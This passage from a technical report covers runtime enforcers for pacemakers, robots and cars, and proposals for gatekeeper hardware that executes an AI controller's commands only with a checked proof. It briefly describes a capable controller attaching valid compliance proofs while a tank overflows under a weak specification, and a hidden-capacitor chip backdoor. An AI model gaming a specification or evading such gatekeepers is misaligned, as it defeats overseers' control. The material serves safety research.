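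Counting in ticks introduces a small error. If the atrium beats at 201 ms, the device may not register the beat until the next tick, at 210 ms. A pulse 15 ticks later comes at 360 ms, which is 159 ms after the beat. To keep the real delay within 150 ms, the enforcer has to count 14 ticks instead of 15. The minimum interval needs no correction, because registering a ventricular beat late only makes the enforcer wait longer.

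The enforcer can also edit the heart's signals before the pacemaker receives them. It checks each input against a copy of the automaton without the outputs. If several replacements are legal, one version of the enforcer picks the one closest to the original. Such edits are reasonable if a lead has picked up noise, and pacemakers already ignore some signals that arrive shortly after a ventricular event. But as with the sliding gate's switches, deleting the signal of a real beat that comes too early doesn't undo the beat. In Roop's example, the minimum interval applies only to pulses, which the enforcer controls.

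Enforcement adds very little time. Pinisetty and colleagues measured an enforcer that kept atrial and ventricular signals from coinciding. On a 1 GHz ARM processor, it raised a pacemaker program's mean time per tick from 7.3 to 8.3 microseconds, about 14%. With a faulty heart model in the loop, the time rose from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds, about 12%. Either increase is roughly one ten-thousandth of a 10 ms tick.

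Roop prefers to build the enforcer in hardware, because a device that can edit every signal would be catastrophic if it were faulty or an attacker took it over. A circuit for all five rules added at least 206 nanoseconds, or 20 microseconds at the slow clock rate he assumes. Its size depends more on how an engineer combines the rules. A single automaton for all five had 5 states and 19 transitions. Joining five separate automata gave 17 states and 304 transitions, because each of the four timed rules has two normal states, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations plus a violation state. Checking the circuit took 0.08 seconds for the single automaton and 12.6 seconds for the joined automata.

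### Deadlines need time to pass

Without a deadline, "a ventricular event eventually follows each atrial event" has the same form as the stop-request rule, so no finite record can confirm or refute it. The 150 ms limit makes it a safety property. With 10 ms ticks, a record with an atrial beat at tick 20 and no ventricular event after it through tick 35 is a bad prefix.

This relies on the ticks continuing. Many theories of real time use traces that contain only events and their times. Suppose an atrial beat at 200 ms is followed by infinitely many other events at 250 ms, 275 ms, 287.5 ms and so on, so that time never reaches 300 ms. No ventricular event occurs, so the trace breaks the rule. But every finite beginning of the trace could still be followed by a ventricular event before 350 ms, so there is no bad prefix.

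If we exclude traces in which time stops advancing like this, every violation has a bad prefix again. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, argues that such deadlines resemble safety properties because time is implicitly assumed to progress. The enforcer's hardware must also satisfy this assumption, because if its clock stalls, its counter never reaches 15 and it never sends the pulse.

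A related problem affects monitors that change state only when an event arrives. In an example from Bollig, a system either produces an error event before time 1 or produces nothing until after time 100. At time 1, the absence of an event shows that no error has occurred, but a monitor that waits for events can't detect this for another 99 time units. For a pacemaker, the delay could be fatal, since a heart that has stopped may produce no further events. Bollig suggests timeouts, and an enforcer that runs at every tick has them built in.

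Bollig also extends monitorability to timed records, with the same requirement that every finite record have some continuation that settles the rule. He proves that any rule of the form "always ψ" is monitorable if ψ refers only to the present and the past. The pacemaker's deadline fits this form because it requires that, at every moment, each atrial event more than 150 ms old was followed by a ventricular event within 150 ms. No algorithm can decide monitorability for all rules given as general timed automata with real-valued clocks. The pacemaker's automata are easier because their clocks only need to count up to a fixed limit, which leaves finitely many states to check.

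### Two rules that conflict

An enforcer may be unable to keep all the rules at once, even if it can enforce each one separately. Suppose the ventricle beats at 0 ms, the atrium beats at 200 ms, and the ventricle then fails to beat by itself.

| Time | What happens | Atrioventricular deadline | Upper rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Ventricular beat | Nothing due | No pulse before 400 ms |
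| 200 ms | Atrial beat | Pulse due by 350 ms | No pulse yet |
| 350 ms | No natural beat | Requires a pulse now | Forbids a pulse |
| 400 ms | | Already broken if no pulse came | Permits a pulse |

An enforcer with only the deadline sends a pulse at 350 ms. An enforcer with only the upper rate limit removes any pulse before 400 ms. If an enforcer has both rules, sending a pulse at 350 ms breaks the rate limit and sending nothing breaks the deadline.

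The atrial beat at 200 ms puts the system in a doomed state. The enforcer couldn't have prevented that beat, and the atrium may do the same after any ventricular event. Since the lower rate rule always requires another ventricular event, the five rules have no winning region if they apply to real beats, and looking further ahead doesn't help.

Checking the enforcer's circuit may not reveal this conflict, because the enforcer can edit the heart's signals. If it deletes the atrial beat at 200 ms, the edited record contains no atrial event and no pulse is due at 350 ms. Real pacemakers similarly ignore atrial signals for a set period after a ventricular event, because those signals may be spurious. With the settings here, a period of 250 ms would remove the conflict, because an atrial beat at 250 ms sets a deadline of 400 ms. The drawback is that the ventricles don't follow a genuine early atrial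 beat on time.

The other solution is to let one rule override the other. Pinisetty and colleagues explain in their paper on pacemaker security that a pacemaker delays the ventricular pulse until the upper rate interval has expired. In this example, it would send the pulse at 400 ms, 50 ms after the original deadline. The revised rule sets the deadline at 150 ms after the atrial event or 400 ms after the last ventricular event, whichever is later. An enforcer can uphold both this rule and the upper rate limit, but choosing the rule is a medical decision.

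An enforcer can avoid some timing conflicts by acting early. Suppose the atrial escape interval and the lower rate interval were both 1,000 ms. An atrial and a ventricular pulse could then be due at the same tick, but the device is not allowed to send both at once. An enforcer that looks one tick ahead can send the atrial pulse early, at 990 ms, and the ventricular pulse on time, at 1,000 ms.

### Shields with real-valued clocks

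Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, compute shields for rules that use real-valued clocks instead of ticks. As with the vehicle and the wall, the shield keeps the system in the winning region of a game, but here waiting also counts as a move and can lose the game.

In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a light switch that is off has to blink at least once every 3 time units. Once 3 units have passed without a blink, any further delay would break the rule. The shield has to act before it is clear whether the switch was about to blink, so it may take over even if the switch was working correctly. The researchers call this a last-chance action and allow for it in their definition of unnecessary interference. A shield that gives the controller a list of permitted actions instead removes "wait" from the list.

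Clocks also make it harder for the shield to return control after a fault. If the switch sends an unexpected "off" signal, it may or may not have restarted its internal timer. Like the shield for the traffic lights, this one tracks the possible explanations and returns control once all the remaining ones put the switch in the same state. This may never happen, because a fault can change a clock that the system never resets, leaving the shield and the system permanently out of sync.

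Bloem and colleagues tested a shield on simulated platoons of cars, in which a learned controller earned rewards for keeping the cars close together. In 1,000 runs without a shield, there were 13 crashes with four cars and 983 with ten. With the shield, there were no crashes, and the average reward fell from 1,070 to 685 for four cars but rose from 170 to 608 for ten, where most unshielded runs had ended early in a crash.

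### A robot that must return to its dock

Many rules have no natural deadline, such as one requiring a warehouse robot to eventually return to its dock. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound" without knowing what the bound is. The paper adds an operator to temporal logic that requires a single bound to work for the whole system. A local checker can't test such a rule while the bound is unknown, because any wait so far might still be within it. An engineer who wants some assurance that the robot will return has three options.

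One way to enforce a promise with no deadline is to choose a deadline. Suppose the robot must be back within 10 minutes and is 60 metres from the dock. At 0.5 metres per second it needs 2 minutes, so the enforcer has to send it back after 8 minutes at the latest. This turns the promise into a safety property, but it forbids returning at 11 minutes, which the original rule allowed. If a pallet can block the corridor for longer than 10 minutes, no enforcer can guarantee the deadline.

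Another option is a progress measure, a number that must keep falling until the robot arrives. For example, the measure could be the length of the route to the dock in whole metres, with a rule that it must fall by at least 1 every 10 seconds. A robot that starts 60 metres away and follows this rule gets back within 600 seconds. The rule is also a safety property, because 10 seconds without the required fall is a bad prefix. The checker needs only the last value and a timer, and it detects a stalled robot within seconds rather than minutes.

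The size of each step matters. If the distance only had to get smaller, a robot 8 metres away could move to 4 metres, then 2, then 1, and keep halving the distance without ever arriving. A progress measure also needs a map, and it forbids detours. If a pallet blocks the route and the only alternative is 90 metres long, the measure jumps upwards. The rule could allow a limited number of new routes. With three of them, each at most 100 metres, the robot still returns within

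(60 + 3 × 100) × 10 = 3,600 seconds.

If the robot may change its route without limit, the guarantee disappears.

The last option is to prove at design time that the robot always returns. The engineer can assume that someone eventually clears a blocked corridor, without specifying when, so the original promise still needs no deadline. But that assumption is itself a liveness property, so no record can refute it, and the proof sets no limit on how long the return may take. It also covers only the controller that the engineer analysed, and the engineer has to redo the proof whenever a software change affects it.

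### Safety rules that strand a machine

An enforcer that upholds only safety properties doesn't ensure that the robot gets home, and it may make the return impossible. Suppose driving uses 0.1% of the battery per metre, standing still uses nothing, and the rule is that the battery never falls below 10%. If the robot is 60 metres from the dock with exactly 10% left, the enforcer has to block every move, so the robot stays there forever without violating the rule.

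A condition called machine closure excludes this. A safety property S and a liveness property L are machine closed if every finite record that S allows has an infinite continuation that satisfies both S and L, so obeying S never makes L unreachable. The battery rule and "the robot eventually returns" are not machine closed, because the record that ends at 60 metres with 10% battery has no such continuation.

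The remedy is to replace S with the safety closure of the combined rule. For the robot, this requires

battery ≥ 10 + 0.1 × d,

where d is the distance to the dock in metres. At 60 metres the robot needs at least 16%. If it drives straight back, each metre lowers both sides by 0.1, so the stronger rule always leaves it a way home. Alpern and Schneider's split of a property into its closure and a liveness property is machine closed for the same reason: every record that the closure allows has a continuation that satisfies the whole property.

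The pacemaker's conflict is also a failure of machine closure, where the liveness property is that time goes on forever. Unless the ventricle beats by itself after the atrial beat at 200 ms, the two rules can both hold only if time never reaches 350 ms.

Machine closure requires only that a suitable continuation exists, even if it depends on someone's help. Suppose the robot enters a storeroom and the door shuts behind it. The rules may still be machine closed, because the robot can return if a person opens the door, but the robot can't make anyone open it. For a game against an environment, the condition has to be stronger. After every record that S allows, the controller must have a strategy that satisfies both S and L whatever the environment does. An enforcer that meets this condition would keep the robot out of the storeroom unless it had another way out, which may be too cautious if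 people open the door every few minutes.

Even this condition only guarantees that the robot can reach the dock. A robot can satisfy it at every tick while circling near the dock forever and never docking.

In a finite game, a progress measure can solve this. An algorithm marks the dock, then in each round marks every safe state with a command whose possible outcomes are all already marked, until a round adds nothing new. From a state marked in round i, the controller can reach the dock within i ticks. An enforcer can therefore require the round number to fall at every tick once the robot has to return. The number of rounds can't exceed the number of states, so a guaranteed return in such a game always has a deadline, even if nobody wrote one down. A promise without any bound needs either infinitely many states or an assumption such as "someone eventually opens the door".

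### Robots that stop in front of each other

Safety filters can also freeze machines that have plenty of battery and no closed doors. Suppose a robot is driving straight towards its goal when it reaches the minimum distance from an obstacle directly ahead. A control barrier function forbids any motion towards the obstacle. If the filter picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the controller commands, that velocity is zero and the robot stops. Nothing has changed at the next tick, so the robot stays where it is.

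*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) measured this effect with four simulated robots. The robots started on four sides of an open area, each 10 units from the centre, and had to swap positions. The controller combined a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use as a progress measure. Here it was the squared distance to the goal. The controller had to satisfy the barrier condition but could violate the progress condition at a penalty. The average distance to the goals stopped falling at around time step 70, with all four robots stuck near the centre.

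The same work removes the deadlock by rotating the direction in which each robot seeks its goal, so that the robots steer round one another. It does this only when they are close together, to avoid unnecessary detours. Four real robots also completed the swap using this method while a fifth stood in the middle as an obstacle.

Adding a progress condition is a common remedy. In *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026), a barrier function kept a simulated moving point safe but didn't bring it to its goal, so the paper proposed adding a Lyapunov function. The four robots show that this isn't always enough when safety takes priority. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that the combination can create unwanted resting points on the boundary of the safe set, some of which are stable. A robot at a stable resting point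 drifts back after a small push, so random disturbances may not free it.

Freezing is not inevitable, though. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter on a robot whose learned controller turns camera images and instructions into movements. With the filter, collisions fell from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes, and task success went from 62.93% to 61.38%. The difference in task success wasn't statistically significant, but the test couldn't establish that the two rates were equivalent either. Deadlock may be less likely when a hazard moves out of the way by itself than when several robots are waiting for each other.

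Robots in narrow spaces have little room to steer round one another, so one has to give way. Gouru, Lakkoju and colleagues (2024), in *LiveNet*, point out that existing methods often resolve a deadlock only after every robot has stopped, whereas people slow down before they reach a doorway. Their controller likewise changes a robot's speed but not its path, and it succeeded in 30% more scenarios than methods based on model predictive control. In the tests of *LIVEPOINT* (2025), one of these methods, with fixed-parameter barrier functions, caused a deadlock at an intersection and a collision in a doorway.

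*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) shows how to exclude deadlock by design for robots whose straight corridors cross. A deadlock here is a state in which every robot has zero speed and a zero command, and none has cleared the crossing. A central controller uses a matrix that specifies which robot in each pair should tend to yield. These preferences affect the robots' speeds before the safety condition becomes active, so identical robots arriving together don't all behave the same way. The paper gives conditions on the matrix and on the robots' ordinary controllers under which no deadlock state exists and the robots stay safe. The result depends on the controller having every robot's state, and a local checker on one robot's motor doesn't have that information.

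## Proposals for devices that act only on proved commands

The checkers described so far either do their own reasoning or store the results of reasoning that someone did in advance. Another approach leaves the reasoning to the controller, which sends each command with a proof that it obeys the rules. The device at the actuator only has to check the proof. This works even if nobody understands or trusts the controller, because a false statement has no valid proof. The idea comes mainly from people who worry about AI systems more capable than their operators, but it would suit any controller too complicated to inspect.

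### Provable contracts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the action takes place. They call a physical device governed by such a contract "provably compliant hardware", and their examples are drones, robots, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI. The contract can check individual actions as they arise or a whole program in advance. Checking a program in advance uses proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy the specification. "Meta-contracts" restrict how anyone may change the other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

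Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, later put the central rule more simply: the contract executes an action if and only if its proof checks.

The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes a single pass through it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, and Omohundro's essay mentions another with 708 lines. A person can read a program of that size line by line. In their scheme, AI may write the controller's code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

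Proponents want these devices to provide very strong guarantees. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he meant "provable" in the sense that the laws of physics make harm impossible, not in the sense of persuading a judge.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three components. The world model, which this report calls an environment model, describes how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof, or otherwise with a bound on the probability of failure. According to a footnote, "safety" here doesn't have Alpern and Schneider's technical meaning, so a specification may also contain promises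 or rules that compare several runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model because a verifier without one can check only how outputs relate to inputs, while people usually care about outcomes. Such a verifier could check that a command stays within a torque limit, but not that it won't cause a collision.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A torque limit meets this standard if the rule concerns only the command, since a comparison with the limit keeps the command below 50 Nm in any world in which the device works.

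One system can combine several levels, with a detailed model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people nearby. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to cover all of them. The safety games for vehicles treat the environment the same way.

### Checking a braking plan

Suppose a car is 65 metres from a wall, driving at 20 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its controller wants to keep the same speed for one more second. As a certificate, it sends this plan:

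| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Command for the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 20 | Keep speed |
| 1 | 45 | 20 | Brake |
| 2 | 27.5 | 15 | Brake |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | Brake |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5 | Brake |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Stay stopped |

The device compares the first row with its own readings. It then checks that each row follows from the one above, that the distance stays positive and that the final speed is zero. If every check passes, it passes on the first command and stores the rest of the plan. If the controller fails to send a valid new plan within the next second, the device carries out the stored plan, as a car with a fail-safe trajectory does.

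A formula would work as well as a certificate for braking in a straight line. A certificate is more useful when the plan is hard to find, as with a swerve between two obstacles. The device can check the swerve even if it could never have found that path itself, so it can rely on the proof instead of its own lookahead.

If the environment can interfere, a single path isn't enough, and the certificate has to describe a set of states that the car can stay in. Take the car that moves up to three cells per tick, where the environment may push a moving car one cell further. The winning region requires at least 1, 1, 3 and 6 cells of distance at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3. An algorithm found these numbers by repeatedly marking states, but a device can check them in four steps:

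- At speed 3 with at least 6 cells, the car brakes to speed 2 and moves at most 3 cells, which leaves at least 3.
- At speed 2 with at least 3 cells, it brakes to speed 1 and moves at most 2 cells, which leaves at least 1.
- At speed 1 with at least 1 cell, it brakes to speed 0 and doesn't move.
- At speed 0, it stays where it is.

Every step leads to a state that meets the minimum for its new speed, so the car can remain safe forever. If the controller's certificate gave 5 cells as the minimum at speed 3, the first step would fail, because the car might end up 2 cells from the wall at speed 2. A certificate that gave 9 cells would pass, because the check establishes that the region is safe but not that it is as large as possible.

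### Where the premises come from

All four steps depend on the assumption that a push moves the car at most one cell. If the wind can push it two cells, the certificate still passes, but the car may hit the wall. Checking the certificate can't reveal this problem, because the arithmetic is correct.

The device therefore can't let the controller choose the premises. A controller that could assume braking of 50 m/s² could prove that almost any speed is safe. The premises must be in the contract or come from trusted sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro list "provably valid sensors" among their open problems and suggest comparing several sensors, since an attacker may alter the signal from one.

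Redundant sensors can give a proof contradictory premises, which in ordinary logic imply every statement. Suppose one sensor measures the distance to a wall as 40 metres, another measures it as 43, and the contract treats both readings as exact. The controller can then produce a formally valid proof that any command is safe, including full acceleration. If the contract instead allows each sensor an error of 2 metres, the readings are consistent and the true distance must be between 41 and 42 metres. If the sensors' error ranges don't overlap, the device should reject every proof and use its fallback.

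The proof also has to apply when the command takes effect. If the controller and the device together need 0.2 seconds to produce and check a proof, a car at 20 m/s moves 4 metres in that time, so the plan must start from the car's predicted position after the delay. Very long proofs may take too long to check even in a single pass. Omohundro points to cryptographic methods that compress a long proof into a short certificate, but the controller must still produce the long proof in time.

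### When no valid proof arrives

A device that does nothing without a proof can cause harm by standing idle, as can an enforcer that can only halt. This is a risk for a pacemaker or a cooling pump, but not for a DNA synthesis machine. Where idleness is dangerous, the contract needs a default action, and someone has to prove in advance that this action is safe from every state in which the device might need it.

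Tegmark and Omohundro want devices to erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, so that an attacker can't take control of them. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger this erasure just to disable a device. An attacker who targets a cooling pump may only want to disable it.

### Certificates for different rules

What the controller has to prove, and what the device has to take on trust, depends on the rule:

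| Rule | What the certificate has to contain | What the device has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The torque command stays below 50 Nm | Nothing beyond the command | That no other path leads to the motor |
| The pump stays off for w cycles after a low reading | Nothing, if the device counts the cycles itself | The level sensor and, if the aim is to protect the pump, the inflow rate behind w |
| The car stops before the wall | A plan that ends at rest, or a set of states the car can stay in | Position, speed, braking strength, delay, and that the wall doesn't move |
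| The car doesn't hit other road users | A safe response to everything they may do | The limits on what they may do |
| The robot eventually returns to its dock | A measure of progress that every later command must reduce, or a proof about the whole controller | The map, and that blocked routes eventually clear |

A proof adds almost nothing for fixed limits and simple interlocks, because the device can apply those rules directly. It may help when several rules together could leave no legal next step. For example, under the conflicting heater and fan rules, the controller can't prove that a legal step would remain after turning on the heater, so the device rejects the command.

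With proofs about stopping and about other road users, the device does not have to do a search. A proof about the controller's program covers every trace the program can produce, so it can also establish that rules hold when monitoring cannot, such as the rule that every stop request is eventually obeyed. To show that an infusion pump always sends the same commands for the same readings, it is enough to prove that the program starts in the same state each time and uses nothing except those readings.

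A proof that a robot will eventually return has to cover the whole program. A proof attached to a single command can show only that the robot is still able to return, unless the proof includes a progress measure that decreases with each command.

### Has the problem only moved?

Some people who like formal verification think the proposal promises too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing software, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and argues that every gap between them causes serious difficulty. A verifier may prove that a system is safe under its specification and world model, but someone still has to show that the model matches the world well enough. He thinks the proof hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", and he would rather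 spend the time directly examining what might go wrong and why.

Hatfield-Dodds's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should operate only with a proof of safety. If this means proving that a new sequence is harmless to humans, he estimates that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write down the premises of the proof.

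Even with a perfect model of the body, predicting whether a sequence is dangerous would require data on the state of a person's cells, because the same sequence might be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Nobody can measure a whole body in that much detail. In addition, a proof that comes with a machine describes only its design, so the owner has to establish that the physical machine matches that design, with no manufacturing defect or hidden circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip, where a rarely used instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door, and they call for hardware that is easier to inspect.

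The demand for initial data is less of an obstacle than it seems when a machine has simple physics. Suppose a part of mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k. Its energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

stays constant without friction and falls with it, so the part never moves further than √(2E/k) from its rest position. If k is 200 newtons per metre and E is at most 1 joule, that distance is 10 centimetres. The proof covers all future time without simulating any of it, and needs only an upper limit on the energy at the start. But a motor that adds energy breaks the argument, so the contract would have to limit the motor too. And nobody has found anything like this bound for the effect of a virus on a human body.

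Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably keeps its rule for n steps in the model will keep it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is correct, but the bound weakens quickly for a device that makes many decisions. At 100 decisions per second and an ε of one in a million, it guarantees a probability of about 70% for an hour of operation and only 0.02% for a day. The actual risk may be far lower, but using the bound to show that would require justifying a much smaller ε.

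They also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated harmful plans would need to predict the world reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will probably work, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that might happen. The attacker's model may also be a neural network that nobody can audit, a kind of model that Dalrymple and colleagues place near the bottom of their scale.

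Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is hard to dispute, and a written limit on braking is much easier to test than one implicit in a trained controller. But this reply supports a weaker claim than Tegmark's, because the harm is impossible only if the assumptions hold.

### Rules that are easier to prove

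Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing systems and rules that are easy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend writing code and proof together, since proving things about finished code is often harder. Omohundro gives the example of a memory chip in which certain access patterns can flip bits and so break the assumptions behind a security proof. An AI system could write code that provably never uses those patterns, which avoids the need to model the electrons. This turns a rule about the chip's physical state into a rule about commands, and it works as long as the environment model, which is just a list of the dangerous patterns, is complete.

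The same approach makes a version of the DNA proposal workable. A biosafety board could approve certain sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would make only sequences with a valid signature. Tegmark and Omohundro include signatures among the things a contract may check. The machine then needs no model of the human body. The rule is conservative, since it blocks every harmless sequence that the board hasn't examined. The guarantee covers only which sequences the machine makes, so the board must still judge whether they are harmless to people.

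*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents, as its title indicates, an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers of AI agents. A conservative rule makes this limit less worrying, because an actuator's contract only needs to certify enough safe commands for the machine to do its job, and the controller can be designed to stay within what it can prove.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. But the theorem implies only that an unprovable property fails in some world the axioms allow, which may not be the real one. If a contract omits the width of a tank's inlet pipe, nobody can prove from it that the tank won't overflow within a minute,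 even if the actual pipe is far too narrow for that. A proof may therefore be missing only because a premise is missing. Refusing the command is still the cautious choice, provided that refusing is safe.

So the critics' arguments apply much more strongly to some rules than to others. A torque limit needs no world model, although someone may wire the motor so that commands bypass the device. For an interlock or a stopping rule, the initial data are a few readings, and the model is a few numbers that engineers can measure, such as the inflow rate or the braking strength on a wet road, though they may still get these wrong. Rules involving other drivers depend on limits that nobody can measure for the particular car ahead, so a regulator has to choose them, and the proof shows only that the car meets its own obligations under the rule.

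The critics seem to be right about rules such as "never harm a human". Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm is necessarily incomplete. Young proposes physical safety bounds that hold whatever state the software is in. For example, a motor too weak to exceed 50 Nm needs no proof with each command to stay within that limit.

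### Proofs written by AI

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the production of proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hardest. People had completed both for a few systems, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, but only with enormous effort.

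AI has since made both much easier. Omohundro reports that the theorem-proving model Kimina-Prover-72B achieved 92.2% on miniF2F, a standard test of formal mathematical proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

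Writing proofs no longer looks like the main bottleneck for a controller that engineers can verify before they install it. But neither the mathematical proofs nor the proofs about compiled code required much knowledge of the physical world. A mathematics problem states everything that a proof may assume, so nobody has to measure anything. For compiled code, the processor's instruction set defines what each instruction should do, and chip makers work hard to ensure that their chips comply. No comparable specification defines how pedestrians or worn brakes behave.

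Proofs for individual commands are also harder to produce in one respect, because they have a deadline. An AI system that takes an hour to find a difficult proof cannot help with a brake command due in 10 milliseconds. It seems more practical to have the AI prove in advance that a region or a whole controller is safe, so that the device only has to look up the current state, as with the four minimum distances for the car.

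Better provers may make a weak specification more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for what people want may become unreliable once a system optimises for it. In the simulated water plant, the original rule for the first tank didn't mention the outlet valve, so a capable controller could have attached a valid proof of compliance to every command while the second tank overflowed.

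This leaves the specification and the world model as the slow steps, and AI can help with both. Omohundro notes that language models can already translate textbook descriptions into formal ones, which tend to be 4 to 10 times as long. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models of their surroundings that a program can formally analyse. It also cites work in which researchers could measure the error caused by such a model's simplifications. Like the result of a brake test, a measured error applies only to the conditions of the test.

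### What has been funded

The largest test of these ideas, *Safeguarded AI*, was meant to include physical systems. Dalrymple initially led the £59 million programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's calls for proposals set out plans to build mathematical tools, give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning, and use the resulting "gatekeeper AI" in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

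ARIA has since dropped its original plan for the machine-learning part and put more effort into the tools, because general AI models were improving so fast that specialised ones no longer seemed worth building. It then moved the applications towards cybersecurity and cancelled the second call for cyber-physical projects, but let existing projects finish. One of these, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of their processes.

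ARIA also attributes the second change to the speed of AI progress. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than an open chat service, but it had wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. The change therefore doesn't mean that ARIA considers physical systems too hard to model, and energy grids remain on its list of possible demonstrations. But in a funding call that ran until July 2026, ARIA asked which ambitious, security-critical systems teams could verify now, and invited other teams to attack the results. For now, the money is going to software and hardware security, where much of the world model already exists as a technical specification.
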